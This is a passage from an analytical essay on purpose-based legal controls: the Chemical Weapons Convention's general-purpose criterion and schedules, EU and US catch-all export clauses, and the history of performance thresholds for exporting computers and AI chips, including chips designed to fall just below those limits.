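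An exception then removes most of these chemicals from the ban. It applies if the holder intends the chemical for peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research or medicine; for protection against toxic chemicals; for military uses that do not depend on toxicity; or for law enforcement. The types and quantities held must also be "consistent with such purposes".

A hospital that buys a drum of isopropanol, the alcohol in many hand sanitisers, to use as a disinfectant holds it lawfully. If the same drum goes to an army laboratory that intends to use it as an ingredient in a chemical weapon, the isopropanol is legally a chemical weapon even before anyone opens the drum. If a small clinic had 100 tonnes of isopropanol, its claim to a medical purpose would probably fail because of the quantity.

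This happened on a large scale in Syria, which joined the Convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons programme. The OPCW included 133 tonnes of isopropanol in the most serious class of Syrian chemicals, according to Equipo Nizkor's *All Syrian Category 1 chemicals destroyed* (2014). Isopropanol is not on any of the treaty's lists.

Article II applies a different test to munitions and devices, which count as chemical weapons if they are "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. An inspector can often see what a shell is for, but can't tell by looking at a drum of industrial alcohol what its owner plans to do with it.

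### Binary weapons

A binary weapon keeps two chemicals apart until use, when they mix and react to form the toxic agent. A ban on finished agents alone would not cover the weapon before then.

The Convention covers binary weapons in two ways. Under Article II, the items it defines as chemical weapons count "together or separately", and the definition of a precursor includes any "key component" of a binary system. The key component is the precursor that plays the largest part in determining how toxic the final product is, and that reacts rapidly with the other chemicals. The less important chemical also counts as a precursor, because it takes part in the reaction. A state therefore cannot escape the ban by having the final reaction take place inside the weapon.

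Syria's stockpile included chemicals of this less important kind. In July 2014 Britain took in 150 tonnes of Syrian "B" precursors to destroy them at commercial plants. The UK government's *UK receives Syrian chemicals for destruction* (2014) describes them as industrial-grade chemicals that British companies handle routinely and that become highly toxic only when mixed with an "A" precursor. They were part of a weapons stockpile because Syria had meant to make weapons with them.

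The American clause on machine gun parts requires one holder to have the full set, but the Convention does not. If two states each held one component and both intended it for a weapon, each would have a chemical weapon. A company that made one component for an ordinary customer, without knowing of the plan, would not have a chemical weapon.

### What the schedules are for

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals for verification, called schedules. They determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely visit, but they do not define the ban. Chlorine is not on any of them because so many industries need it, but a person who releases it to hurt people has still used a chemical weapon, as The Trench, a disarmament website, explains.

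Schedule 1 contains the most toxic known warfare agents and their last-stage precursors, which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, an ingredient in plastics and medicines. Schedule 2 falls between them. Outside Schedule 1, which has its own stricter rules, the duties depend on how much a plant handles in a year:

| Chemical | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
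|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unscheduled organic chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| All unscheduled organic chemicals at a site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

For Schedule 2, the limits apply to producing, processing or consuming the chemical. For the other rows, they apply only to production.

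As with other thresholds, two sites that each stay just below one of these limits don't have to declare anything, even if they exceed it together. But keeping a stock small or divided avoids only declarations and routine inspections. The ban itself has no minimum quantity, so even a very small amount of a chemical is a chemical weapon if its holder means to hurt someone with it.

Companies often handle listed chemicals in diluted form. The treaty requires a declaration for a weak mixture only if the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it pose a risk. Member states turned this test into percentage limits. OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000) exempted mixtures with 30 percent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical from declaration.

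Agreement on the more sensitive Schedule 2A chemicals took until 2009. OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A* Chemicals* (2009) exempted mixtures containing up to 1 percent of these chemicals from declaration, and mixtures containing up to 10 percent if the yearly amount stays below the inspection threshold.

A factory can apply a percentage more easily than a test of how easily a chemical can be recovered. However, the 30 percent rule leaves out total weight, which states were supposed to consider under the treaty. The rule, which dates from 2009, also depends on each state changing its own law. OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025) still asked governments whether they had done so.

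### Salisbury and the 2019 changes

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had reportedly studied. A second incident involving the same chemical killed one person that June. Britain thought Russia was highly likely to be involved, which Russia denied. Using the novichok as a poison was already illegal, but it was not on the Convention's schedules, which had not changed since 1997.

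Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, describes how the United States, Canada and the Netherlands responded by proposing to add two whole families of chemicals to Schedule 1, much as some governments list whole families of drug precursors. The molecules in each family share a core structure with four positions that can vary. By one estimate, the two families contain about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting variants with rings of carbon atoms. Critics said that some of these might not be very toxic and that two families might not be enough.

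Russia objected to the joint proposal and proposed five narrower groups of chemicals. The OPCW's Director-General found that one group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Russia eventually withdrew it. Russia dropped its objection once other states had accepted the other four, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The member states adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The resulting duties to declare the chemicals, set out in OPCW guidance (2020), began on 7 June 2020.

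That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok. The agent shared features with two of the new entries, but none of them covered it. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long or sophisticated.

The purpose test did better than the schedules because it covered the new agent without an amendment. But it did not help anyone hold the poisoners to account. Russia first proposed a visit by OPCW experts, but the visit never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia to explain, and it replied with long documents that did not address their questions. When Kelle wrote, none of the 45 states had taken the matter further.

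### Syria's suppliers

Syria is a less direct test because the Convention did not bind it until 2013. Before then, those of Syria's suppliers that had joined the Convention were bound by their promise not to help anyone make chemical weapons.

The largest known British exports of such chemicals to Syria came before the treaty. In July 2014 the foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament in his *Statement on the Historical Role of UK Companies* that British companies had sent Syria three consignments of several hundred tonnes each between 1983 and 1986. The chemicals had uses in plastics and medicines, and no British or international rule controlled them in the early 1980s. Hague thought it likely that Syria had used them to make nerve agents.

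Later exports had licences, and Anthony (2014), in *Exports of Dual-Use Chemicals to Syria*, counts 98 that Germany had granted since 1998, for uses such as etching glass and coating metal. German officials checked whether the stated use was plausible, consulted intelligence on the buyers, and asked whether partner countries had refused similar sales. They found no sign of military use.

The Irish Times' *UK approved several chemical exports to Syria* reported that Britain approved five licences between 2004 and 2010 for more than 4,000 kg of sodium fluoride. Britain approved two more fluoride licences in January 2012, for finishing aluminium shower and window frames. It revoked both that summer, after the EU tightened its sanctions and before anything had been shipped. The UK government's *Statement on exports to Syria* (2013) concluded that "the system works". But both licences had passed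 the check on the chemicals' purpose, and Britain revoked them only because the sanctions changed.

House of Commons committees called the 2012 decision "irresponsible" and the earlier licences "highly questionable", according to Asharq Al-Awsat. An official inquiry had already named one of the Syrian buyers as a front company for Iraq's nuclear programme, and the minister was not certain that officials had considered this. As of January 2014, Anthony had found no evidence that the licensed German and British exports contributed to Syria's arsenal, though he could not rule it out.

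He also notes that a large weapons programme needs tens or hundreds of tonnes of chemicals, which would be hard to hide if countries shared information about small sales. By his figures, German licences for hydrogen fluoride never exceeded 40 tonnes in a year but totalled roughly 200 tonnes between 1999 and 2010. An official who judged each application separately could easily have missed that total. Some of the yearly amounts are uncertain, and the total does not show that Syria misused any of the chemical.

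The clearest failure involved ventilation fans, which were not on any control list. In 2003 a British exporter asked the authorities about selling some to Syria. Officials reviewed the sale before the fans left, as if it needed a licence, but did not have enough evidence about their intended use to refuse it. Hague later told Parliament that Syria appeared to have diverted the fans to a chemical weapons facility.

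Some exporters may never apply for a licence. Three campaign groups later obtained documents about exports to Syria of isopropanol made in Germany and another chemical made in Belgium. EU sanctions law required prior permission for both. According to TRIAL International's *German and Belgian authorities react to new findings*, the German agency said it had granted no permission for listed isopropanol, and the Flemish authorities said nobody had asked them for permission to export the Belgian chemical.

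### Proof, inspection and police use

The hardest part of a ban by purpose is establishing the purpose. The condition on types and quantities helps, because a stock with no plausible permitted use counts against its holder even if nobody can prove a plan. Similarly, the treaty's definition of a weapons production facility can cover equipment for making an unscheduled chemical that is usable in weapons and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in that country. These tests work well for rare chemicals but are much weaker for chlorine or isopropanol, since many honest companies hold large stocks of them.

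Kelle also notes that a chemist can tell whether a molecule belongs to a family listed in the schedules, but many of the officials who apply the treaty are not chemists. Software could help them, though states would first have to agree on how to test and approve it.

Another criticism is that the ban applies to chemicals whether or not they are listed, but routine inspection mostly follows the lists. The treaty partly addresses this by allowing inspections of factories that make unscheduled organic chemicals. But inspectors there aim particularly to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and they may test samples for undeclared scheduled chemicals. They could therefore miss a new agent that is on no schedule.

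Inspections are also infrequent. Each year a state can receive no more than 20 inspections of its Schedule 3 sites and other chemical factories combined, and fewer if it has declared fewer than 340 sites. In a state with 1,000 sites, inspectors could visit at most 2 percent of them a year.

Under the treaty, a member state with serious suspicions about a site can request a challenge inspection, and the inspected state may learn the location only 12 hours before the team lands. These inspections do not depend on the schedules, so on paper they are the best answer to the criticism. Kelle doubts that states are willing to use them. After the Navalny poisoning, he thought a challenge inspection might not show who was responsible and would certainly divide the members further.

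The exception for law enforcement caused a separate dispute. The treaty forbids riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use them domestically. It permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that police may also use toxic chemicals for other purposes, but it doesn't specify which. A government could try to develop incapacitating chemicals and say they were for the police.

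There was also disagreement over whether the purpose test covered riot control agents at all. In *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued that it did, because every riot control agent also fits the definition of a toxic chemical. On that reading, the police need a genuine law enforcement purpose, and the type and size of their stocks must suit it. In December 2021, the member states narrowed the law enforcement exception by deciding that it does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

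### Current standing

Almost every country belongs to the Convention. Anthony counted 188 members at the start of 2013, and Somalia and Syria joined that year. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, the members finished destroying all their declared stockpiles in July 2023. Those stockpiles did not include any weapons a state had kept secret. After the Salisbury attack, Britain told the OPCW that Russia had for years failed to declare chemical weapons programmes dating from the 1970s, an accusation Russia rejected.

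## Catch-all clauses in export control

Export law's catch-all clauses also apply a purpose test, even to goods as ordinary as a steel pipe or a cheap microchip. Much of the detail in these clauses concerns who has to find out what a buyer intends and how sure they have to be.

### What the lists missed

The EU's control list has more than 1,800 entries, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Many set a technical threshold. A machine tool, for instance, may need a licence only if it positions its cutter more precisely than a stated figure, so a buyer can order a slightly less precise machine or look for parts instead.

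In the 1970s, Pakistan's nuclear programme bought equipment through a network of agents in Europe linked to the metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Their purchases included high-frequency inverters, which control the power supply to electric motors, from the British subsidiary of Emerson Electric. The inverters were not on Britain's control list, and the buyers said they were for a textile mill. Britain began to control them in 1978, after the MP Frank Allaun raised the sale in Parliament. Pakistan's agents then went to Canada and bought components for making inverters.

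Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ordered 52 large steel tubes from the British company Sheffield Forgemasters, supposedly as pipes for a petrochemical plant. Britain's trade department had advised that they did not need an export licence. In April 1990, after the other 44 had left Britain, customs officers at Teesport seized the last eight, which were sections of the barrel of a giant gun. The export control list covered gun barrels, but officials had only the buyer's description of the tubes.

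### The American response

The United States introduced its first catch-all clause in the early 1980s, for nuclear end uses only, according to the Commerce Department official Nilsson (2000) in *"Catch All" Controls*. The United States then discovered that Iraq was using unsophisticated dual-use items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990, and in 1991 the Commerce Department issued the main rules, which extended the catch-all approach to those weapons.

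At the same time, the US government was shortening its control lists because the Cold War was ending. It processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By then, more than 95 percent of American exports were goods, software and technology that the regulations covered but the control list did not name. The catch-all clauses made the shorter lists easier to accept. The government asked exporters to pick out the few shipments that might be harmful, instead of checking a great many harmless ones itself.

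The current rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The rules on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons can apply to any item subject to the regulations, however ordinary, as Tongele, Johnson and colleagues explain in the BIS training presentation *EAR Part 744*. The rules on conventional military use are narrower. They cover all such items for Russia and Belarus, but generally only specified types for China and four other countries. In November 2026 BIS added an end-use rule for advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

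### The EU's four articles

In the EU, Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) covers unlisted items for three kinds of use: nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the missiles that deliver them; military use in a country under an arms embargo; and use as parts in military goods already exported from the EU illegally.

The definition of military use includes production equipment and "any unfinished products" for use in an arms factory. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the article by leaving the customer to finish the product, as American gun-kit sellers tried to do.

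Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which are products specially designed to monitor people covertly through their data. It applies if a buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The Commission publishes details of a type of sale for exporters across the EU only if every member state agrees that it should need a licence.

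Article 9 lets a member state restrict unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights and draw up a national list, so it can act on a new danger without waiting for international agreement. Article 10 lets other states use that list once they have told an exporter that a particular item may be for a use of concern. The Commission published an updated compilation of these lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

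### How much the exporter has to know

Three levels of knowledge can trigger a catch-all clause. The clearest is when the authority tells the exporter that an item may be for a forbidden use. In both the EU and the United States, the exporter then needs a licence, even if it believes the authority is wrong.

Alternatively, the exporter may already know of a forbidden use. In the EU, an exporter who is "aware" of one must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. In the United States, an exporter who knows must apply for a licence without waiting to hear from the government.

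The hardest case is an exporter who only suspects a forbidden use. Article 4 lets each member state decide whether "grounds for suspecting" such a use are enough to require a licence. American law has no separate category for suspicion, but it defines knowledge broadly. Nilsson explains that knowledge includes having reason to believe that a buyer will use the item in a weapons programme. It also covers exporters who deliberately avoid finding out.

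Suppose a company makes an ordinary steel bearing that falls below every threshold on the lists. A bottling plant orders 200, and the company can ship them without a licence. A trading firm then orders 200 of the same bearings for a factory that makes missiles to carry nuclear warheads. Whether the company needs a licence for the second order depends on what it has learned:

| What the company has learned | EU exporter | US exporter |
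|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | No licence | No licence |
| Grounds to suspect the missile factory | Licence in some member states | Licence if this amounts to reason to believe |
| That the bearings are for missiles | Must notify the authority, which decides | Licence |
| An official warning about the order | Licence | Licence |

The EU clause would cover bearings for a tank factory only if the factory's country was under an arms embargo. The American rule on military use would cover any bearing for a tank factory in Russia, but for one in China it would generally cover only specified types of item.

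### Red flags and the problem of uncertainty

Buyers rarely tell an exporter that an order is for missiles, so regulators publish lists of "red flags", signs that a buyer may not be what it claims to be. Nilsson's example is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. Other common red flags are a customer who is vague about how it will use a product, or who declines the installation and training that normally come with it. A red flag is not proof, but an exporter who ignores one will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

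Exporters objected to catch-all controls from the start. They told the American government that they did not know which end users or end uses it was worried about. A small manufacturer may know little about a customer beyond a website and a delivery address. The government responded with the "is informed" process, in which an exporter can ask about a proposed sale and receive an answer by letter. The government also publishes the names of buyers of concern. Nilsson admitted that catch-all controls had at times burdened both government and industry, but thought the benefit justified it.

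This works well for an exporter with doubts about a particular order, but not for one who has noticed nothing unusual. Buyers can also get around both ways of informing exporters. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so the buyer can try another supplier. Publishing the buyer's name binds every exporter, but it also alerts the buyer, who can start ordering under a different name.

The EU's stricter word, "aware", gives exporters more certainty, but it can also reward a company for asking few questions about its customer, since the company is then less likely to be aware of anything. Article 5 partly deals with this by referring to what the exporter's own due diligence has found, and in October 2024 the Commission published guidelines on how to carry out those checks for surveillance products.

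### Named buyers and personal services

The best-known American list of buyers is the Entity List. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company, person or address when specific facts give the committee reasonable cause to believe that the party poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. An exporter needs a licence for the items specified in the entry if the listed party has any role in the transaction. The exporter only has to check a name, which is much easier than judging a customer's intentions.

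BIS also keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose use of American goods it could not check, for example because it could not locate the company. Exporters must get a signed statement from a listed company about the end use, and cannot use licence exceptions for sales to it. A company that prevents checks for long enough may move to the Entity List. This puts some of the burden of uncertainty on the buyer, who is usually in the best position to resolve it.

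Neither list is complete. Tongele and colleagues report 57 entries on a separate list of military end users, all in China, and warn that exporters must still make their own enquiries about everyone else.

American rules also bar US citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they are, from supporting foreign nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes and certain missile programmes, with some exceptions for particular countries. Support includes arranging sales and giving advice, and the ban applies even if every item involved is foreign. Without it, an American engineer could legally show a foreign factory how to assemble parts that the engineer could not legally ship there.

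The EU also regulates brokers and technical assistance, and its definition of technical assistance includes help with assembly. But by default, these rules apply only to listed items. Member states may extend them to unlisted items, and 15 of the 27 report having done so for brokers.

### Rules that follow the parts

A catch-all clause does not help much if an exporter sends a harmless-looking part to an honest manufacturer abroad, who builds it into another product and sells that product. Three other techniques deal with parts and the products made from them.

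Many list entries cover parts "specially designed" for a controlled product, so that an exporter cannot avoid the entry by sending the product in pieces. Since 2013, the American definition has had two steps. The first covers any part for use in or with the controlled product. The second excludes ordinary items such as screws and washers, and parts equivalent to ones already in production for uncontrolled products. This second step resembles Justice Souter's useful-purpose test for rifle kits.

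Under a minimum-content rule, the United States generally claims control over a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to a heavily sanctioned country such as Iran. A $100,000 machine with $30,000 of such content would be covered, while one with $20,000 would be covered only if it was going to Iran or a similar destination.

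This is an aggregation rule, since it adds up parts that might each be too small to matter. But the maker of the first machine could escape it by replacing $5,000 worth of American parts.

The foreign direct product rule can cover an item with no American parts. It applies to certain products made with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. The United States used it in 2020 to restrict the supply of foreign-made chips to the Chinese company Huawei, and in 2022 against Russia and Belarus. The rule is powerful in chipmaking because so many factories depend on American tools. For the same reason, it gives foreign manufacturers an incentive to replace them.

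The EU regulation has no general minimum-content or direct-product rule. It mainly controls what leaves EU territory and is less able to restrict a European part once a company abroad has built it into a machine.

### Uneven use in Europe

The number of EU member states with the suspicion clause rose from eight of 27 in February 2022 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Information Note*, 2022) to 16 in May 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Information Note*, 2026). Both counts include Belgium, where only some regions apply the clause. The 11 states without it in 2026 include Germany, France, Spain and Poland, as well as the Netherlands, which had it in 2022.

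A buyer whose questions make an Italian supplier suspicious can therefore try a German one, who needs a licence only if the authority intervenes or the supplier actually knows of the forbidden use. As a partial remedy, the regulation requires a government, before granting a licence, to check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale, meaning the same kind of item for the same buyer, and to consult that state. The first government may still approve the sale, and the check happens only if someone has applied for a licence, which the German supplier may never have had to do.

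The Commission's figures for 2024 show that governments license unlisted goods. "Other/non-listed items" made up €3.2 billion, or 9 percent, of the value of individual authorisations. Member states refused 487 applications of all kinds, worth €0.2 billion, or about 0.01 percent of the value of all EU goods exports. So few refusals could mean that dangerous orders are rare, that exporters turn them down before applying for a licence, or that most dangerous orders go unnoticed.

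Reported infringements rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, while penalties rose from 122 to 144. The number of staff hardly changed, so the increase did not come simply from hiring more inspectors. But the totals combine fines with criminal penalties, and violations involving listed goods with those under the catch-all clauses, so they cannot be used to measure how often prosecutors prove what an exporter knew.

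### Foreign parts in Russian weapons

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian experts have taken apart the remains of Russian weapons and recorded the foreign parts inside. War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, a database run by Ukrainian military intelligence, listed 6,107 components from 208 weapons on 30 September 2026. In November, the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, gave figures for individual weapons, which h.ua's *Сибіга* (2026) reported:

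| Weapon | Foreign components |
|---|---|
| Iskander-M ballistic missile | More than 147 |
| Geran-5 jet drone | More than 115 |
| 48N6 missile for the S-400 system | More than 115 |
| Geran-4 drone | More than 46 |

*US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in September that Russia was still using dozens of American- and European-made components in the missiles. The parts came from at least eight countries.

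Ukraine has an interest in tighter sanctions, but the physical parts are strong evidence that some parts get past the controls. It is harder to tell how many do, because the database total grows as experts examine more weapons, and it counts types of parts found, not the volume of trade. Some parts may also have reached Russia before 2022. The figures also don't show what Russia had to pay. Evans lists delay and extra cost among the aims of export controls, and a control can achieve both without stopping every shipment.

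Western governments banned many exports to Russia outright, so the evidence bears on those bans as well as on catch-all clauses. If the bans let these parts through, a clause that depends on knowing the buyer's plans is unlikely to have done better by itself.

Russia also needs machines to make its weapons. In October 2026, Ukrainian intelligence named 30 foreign-made items at Russian arms plants, 17 of them from outside China (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's missile makers use gear from seven countries*). Chinese machines at the plants used European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts. A European supplier may have sold such parts to a Chinese machine builder without knowing where the machines would go.

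### Transshipment

The most serious practical objection to catch-all clauses is that a buyer can order through a country that does not enforce them. Khan's network did this when it supplied Libya. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made centrifuge parts for a customer in Dubai and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, inspectors found the parts on a ship that had been diverted to Italy on its way to Libya. Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law until 2010, and even a catch-all clause would not have required a company to get a licence if it really believed the cover story.

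Nilsson argued in 2000 that all responsible countries should adopt such controls. In April 2004, months after the seizure, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to control exports of materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Thirty-nine governments have introduced largely similar export controls against Russia, but China has not. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) warns that American controls may fail, and may hurt American companies, if buyers can get the same goods elsewhere.

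Regulators have also tried to identify the intermediaries. In 2024 the EU sanctioned more companies outside Russia that supplied Russia's arms industry, and the G7 issued guidance to help exporters recognise common evasion methods. American officials can put an address on the Entity List if it presents a high risk of diversion, so the restrictions also apply to a new company that opens there.

In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on listed companies to any business in which one or more of them together own at least half. This would have stopped a listed company from buying through a new, unlisted subsidiary. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

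## Export limits on computers and the clustering of permitted chips

Export rules on powerful computers have mostly relied on numerical limits. In the 1990s, the US government gave each computer a performance score and required a licence to sell countries such as China and Russia any machine that scored above a set limit. An exporter could easily check a single machine's score, but a buyer could order several machines below the limit and link them.

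### A limit that kept rising

The government wanted to slow other countries' work on nuclear weapons and other military technology. It scored computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the limits back to 1992, when any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. From 1996, the limit depended on which of four tiers the destination was in. Western Europe and Japan were in the first tier and needed no licence, while the fourth, which included Iran and Libya, could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, and the limits that applied to them rose repeatedly:

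| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers improved quickly. By 2004, new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed a licence under the 1996 limits.

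Officials generally set each new limit just above what manufacturers were about to sell in bulk. They chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected an eight-processor machine scoring 26,000 to be widely available within months. The limit of 190,000 matched a popular server with 32 processors. This kept the rule enforceable, but it tied the limit to what was on the market rather than to the danger. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's August 2000 report to Congress justifying the new limit mentioned only 22.

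### The dispute over what was controllable

The 1996 limits relied heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a study for the same departments by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995). It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that those of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. One reason was that small, cheap machines sold in the thousands through resellers are hard to track. The first owner replaces such a machine after about two years, and the manufacturer may not know where it has gone.

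The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study gave no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable and did not estimate the cost of tracking them. GAO thought that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions, because American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

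By then the controls had loosened. Computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, and exporters had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was civilian or military. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine.

GAO's evidence on foreign supply was good, but it concerned complete machines. The 1995 study had also warned about clustering, in which many ordinary computers work on parts of the same problem over a network. A buyer who clustered ordinary computers did not need a foreign supplier of powerful ones.

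### Clusters of ordinary computers

Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) said clustering made the system ineffective. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory said the expertise to build them existed worldwide, including in China and India. One Indian computing centre advertised its clusters even though it was on the Entity List.

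According to Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers, but the result performed at most a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Clusters were also harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand, although this mattered less in countries where skilled labour was cheap. A limit on single machines could still have some effect on problems that could not be divided into parts, and on battlefield uses that needed answers too quickly for a cluster.

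The score had also become unreliable. It depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast data moved between the processor and its memory. In 1997, experts found that a computer's real performance could differ from its score by a factor of two. The score was even less suitable for clusters. The scores of about 20 of the fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 added up to 70,000 MTOPS, but adding scores overstates what a cluster can do, because its computers spend time sharing out tasks and exchanging results.

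GAO collected twelve ideas for fixing the system. Officials could count processors, but experts did not agree on what a processor was. They could run a standard test on each machine, but industry representatives warned that designers would build around any particular test. They could rate a computer at the highest performance it could reach with every processor slot filled, an idea Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer had raised in their 1998 study. This would have dealt with buyers who added processors later, but not with those who linked whole computers. Limits on networking equipment would have addressed clustering directly, but manufacturers around the world already sold such equipment.

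The obvious remedy for clustering is an aggregation rule covering all of a buyer's computers. But a threshold can cover combinations only if someone can see the total, and nobody could. A shop that sold one computer did not know how many others the customer owned or whether the customer would connect them.

President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard to base them on, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

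In April 2006, the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed the previous December (BIS, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The new formula multiplies each processor's rate of high-precision arithmetic by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. This weighting shifted more of the restriction onto specialised machines, which were the hardest to replace with a cluster. But the formula still rated equipment as shipped, so it could not account for what a buyer connected after delivery.

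### Chips just below the limit

Developers train a large AI model by dividing the arithmetic among a cluster of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, so the speed of the connections between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. In late August 2022, the US government told the chip designers Nvidia and AMD not to make certain exports without a licence, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). General rules followed on 7 October in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

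Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two main tests. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia's A100, a popular chip for training AI, met both. Nvidia then released the A800 for the Chinese market, with the same processing speed but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified its newer and much faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. The A800 and H800 were both legal to export without a licence. A slower connection makes a large cluster less efficient, but each chip still computes just as fast, and engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data.

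In October 2023, BIS (2023) revised the controls, which it described as a way to limit China's military modernisation and surveillance. The revised rule dropped the test of connection speed, so any chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence.

With that change alone, a manufacturer could still have avoided the limit by dividing one large chip into several smaller ones that each scored below 4,800. The rule therefore added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only area made with fairly advanced manufacturing methods. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

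Nvidia's published figures for the A100 show how this works. The chip does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has an area of 826 square millimetres:

- Processing score: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- Performance density: 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

The A100 is covered by its score alone. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would score only 1,664, but each would have a third of the area, so the density would still be 6.04 and all three would need licences. Because dividing a chip does not change its density, density works as an aggregation rule that an official can apply to one chip without knowing how many the customer will buy.

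The density test applies only to chips that score at least 1,600, so a quarter of an A100, which would score 1,248, falls outside it. This floor exempts many ordinary chips, and connecting many small chips adds expense, uses more power and reduces speed. But as chips become denser, a chip below the floor gets smaller and cheaper, so the floor will become outdated as the MTOPS limits did.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the new limits by being much slower for its size. It scored about 2,368, with a density of about 2.9. The 2023 rule also set lower limits for moderately powerful chips, one of which began at a score of 2,400, just above the H20's. Yet the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained models. Like MTOPS, the processing score did not include memory speed.

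In April 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence after all, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mainly for stock it could no longer sell. That summer the government agreed to grant licences. Writing to one company closed the gap faster than a new threshold could have, but it meant Nvidia could no longer rely on the published limits when designing a chip.

### Renting chips abroad

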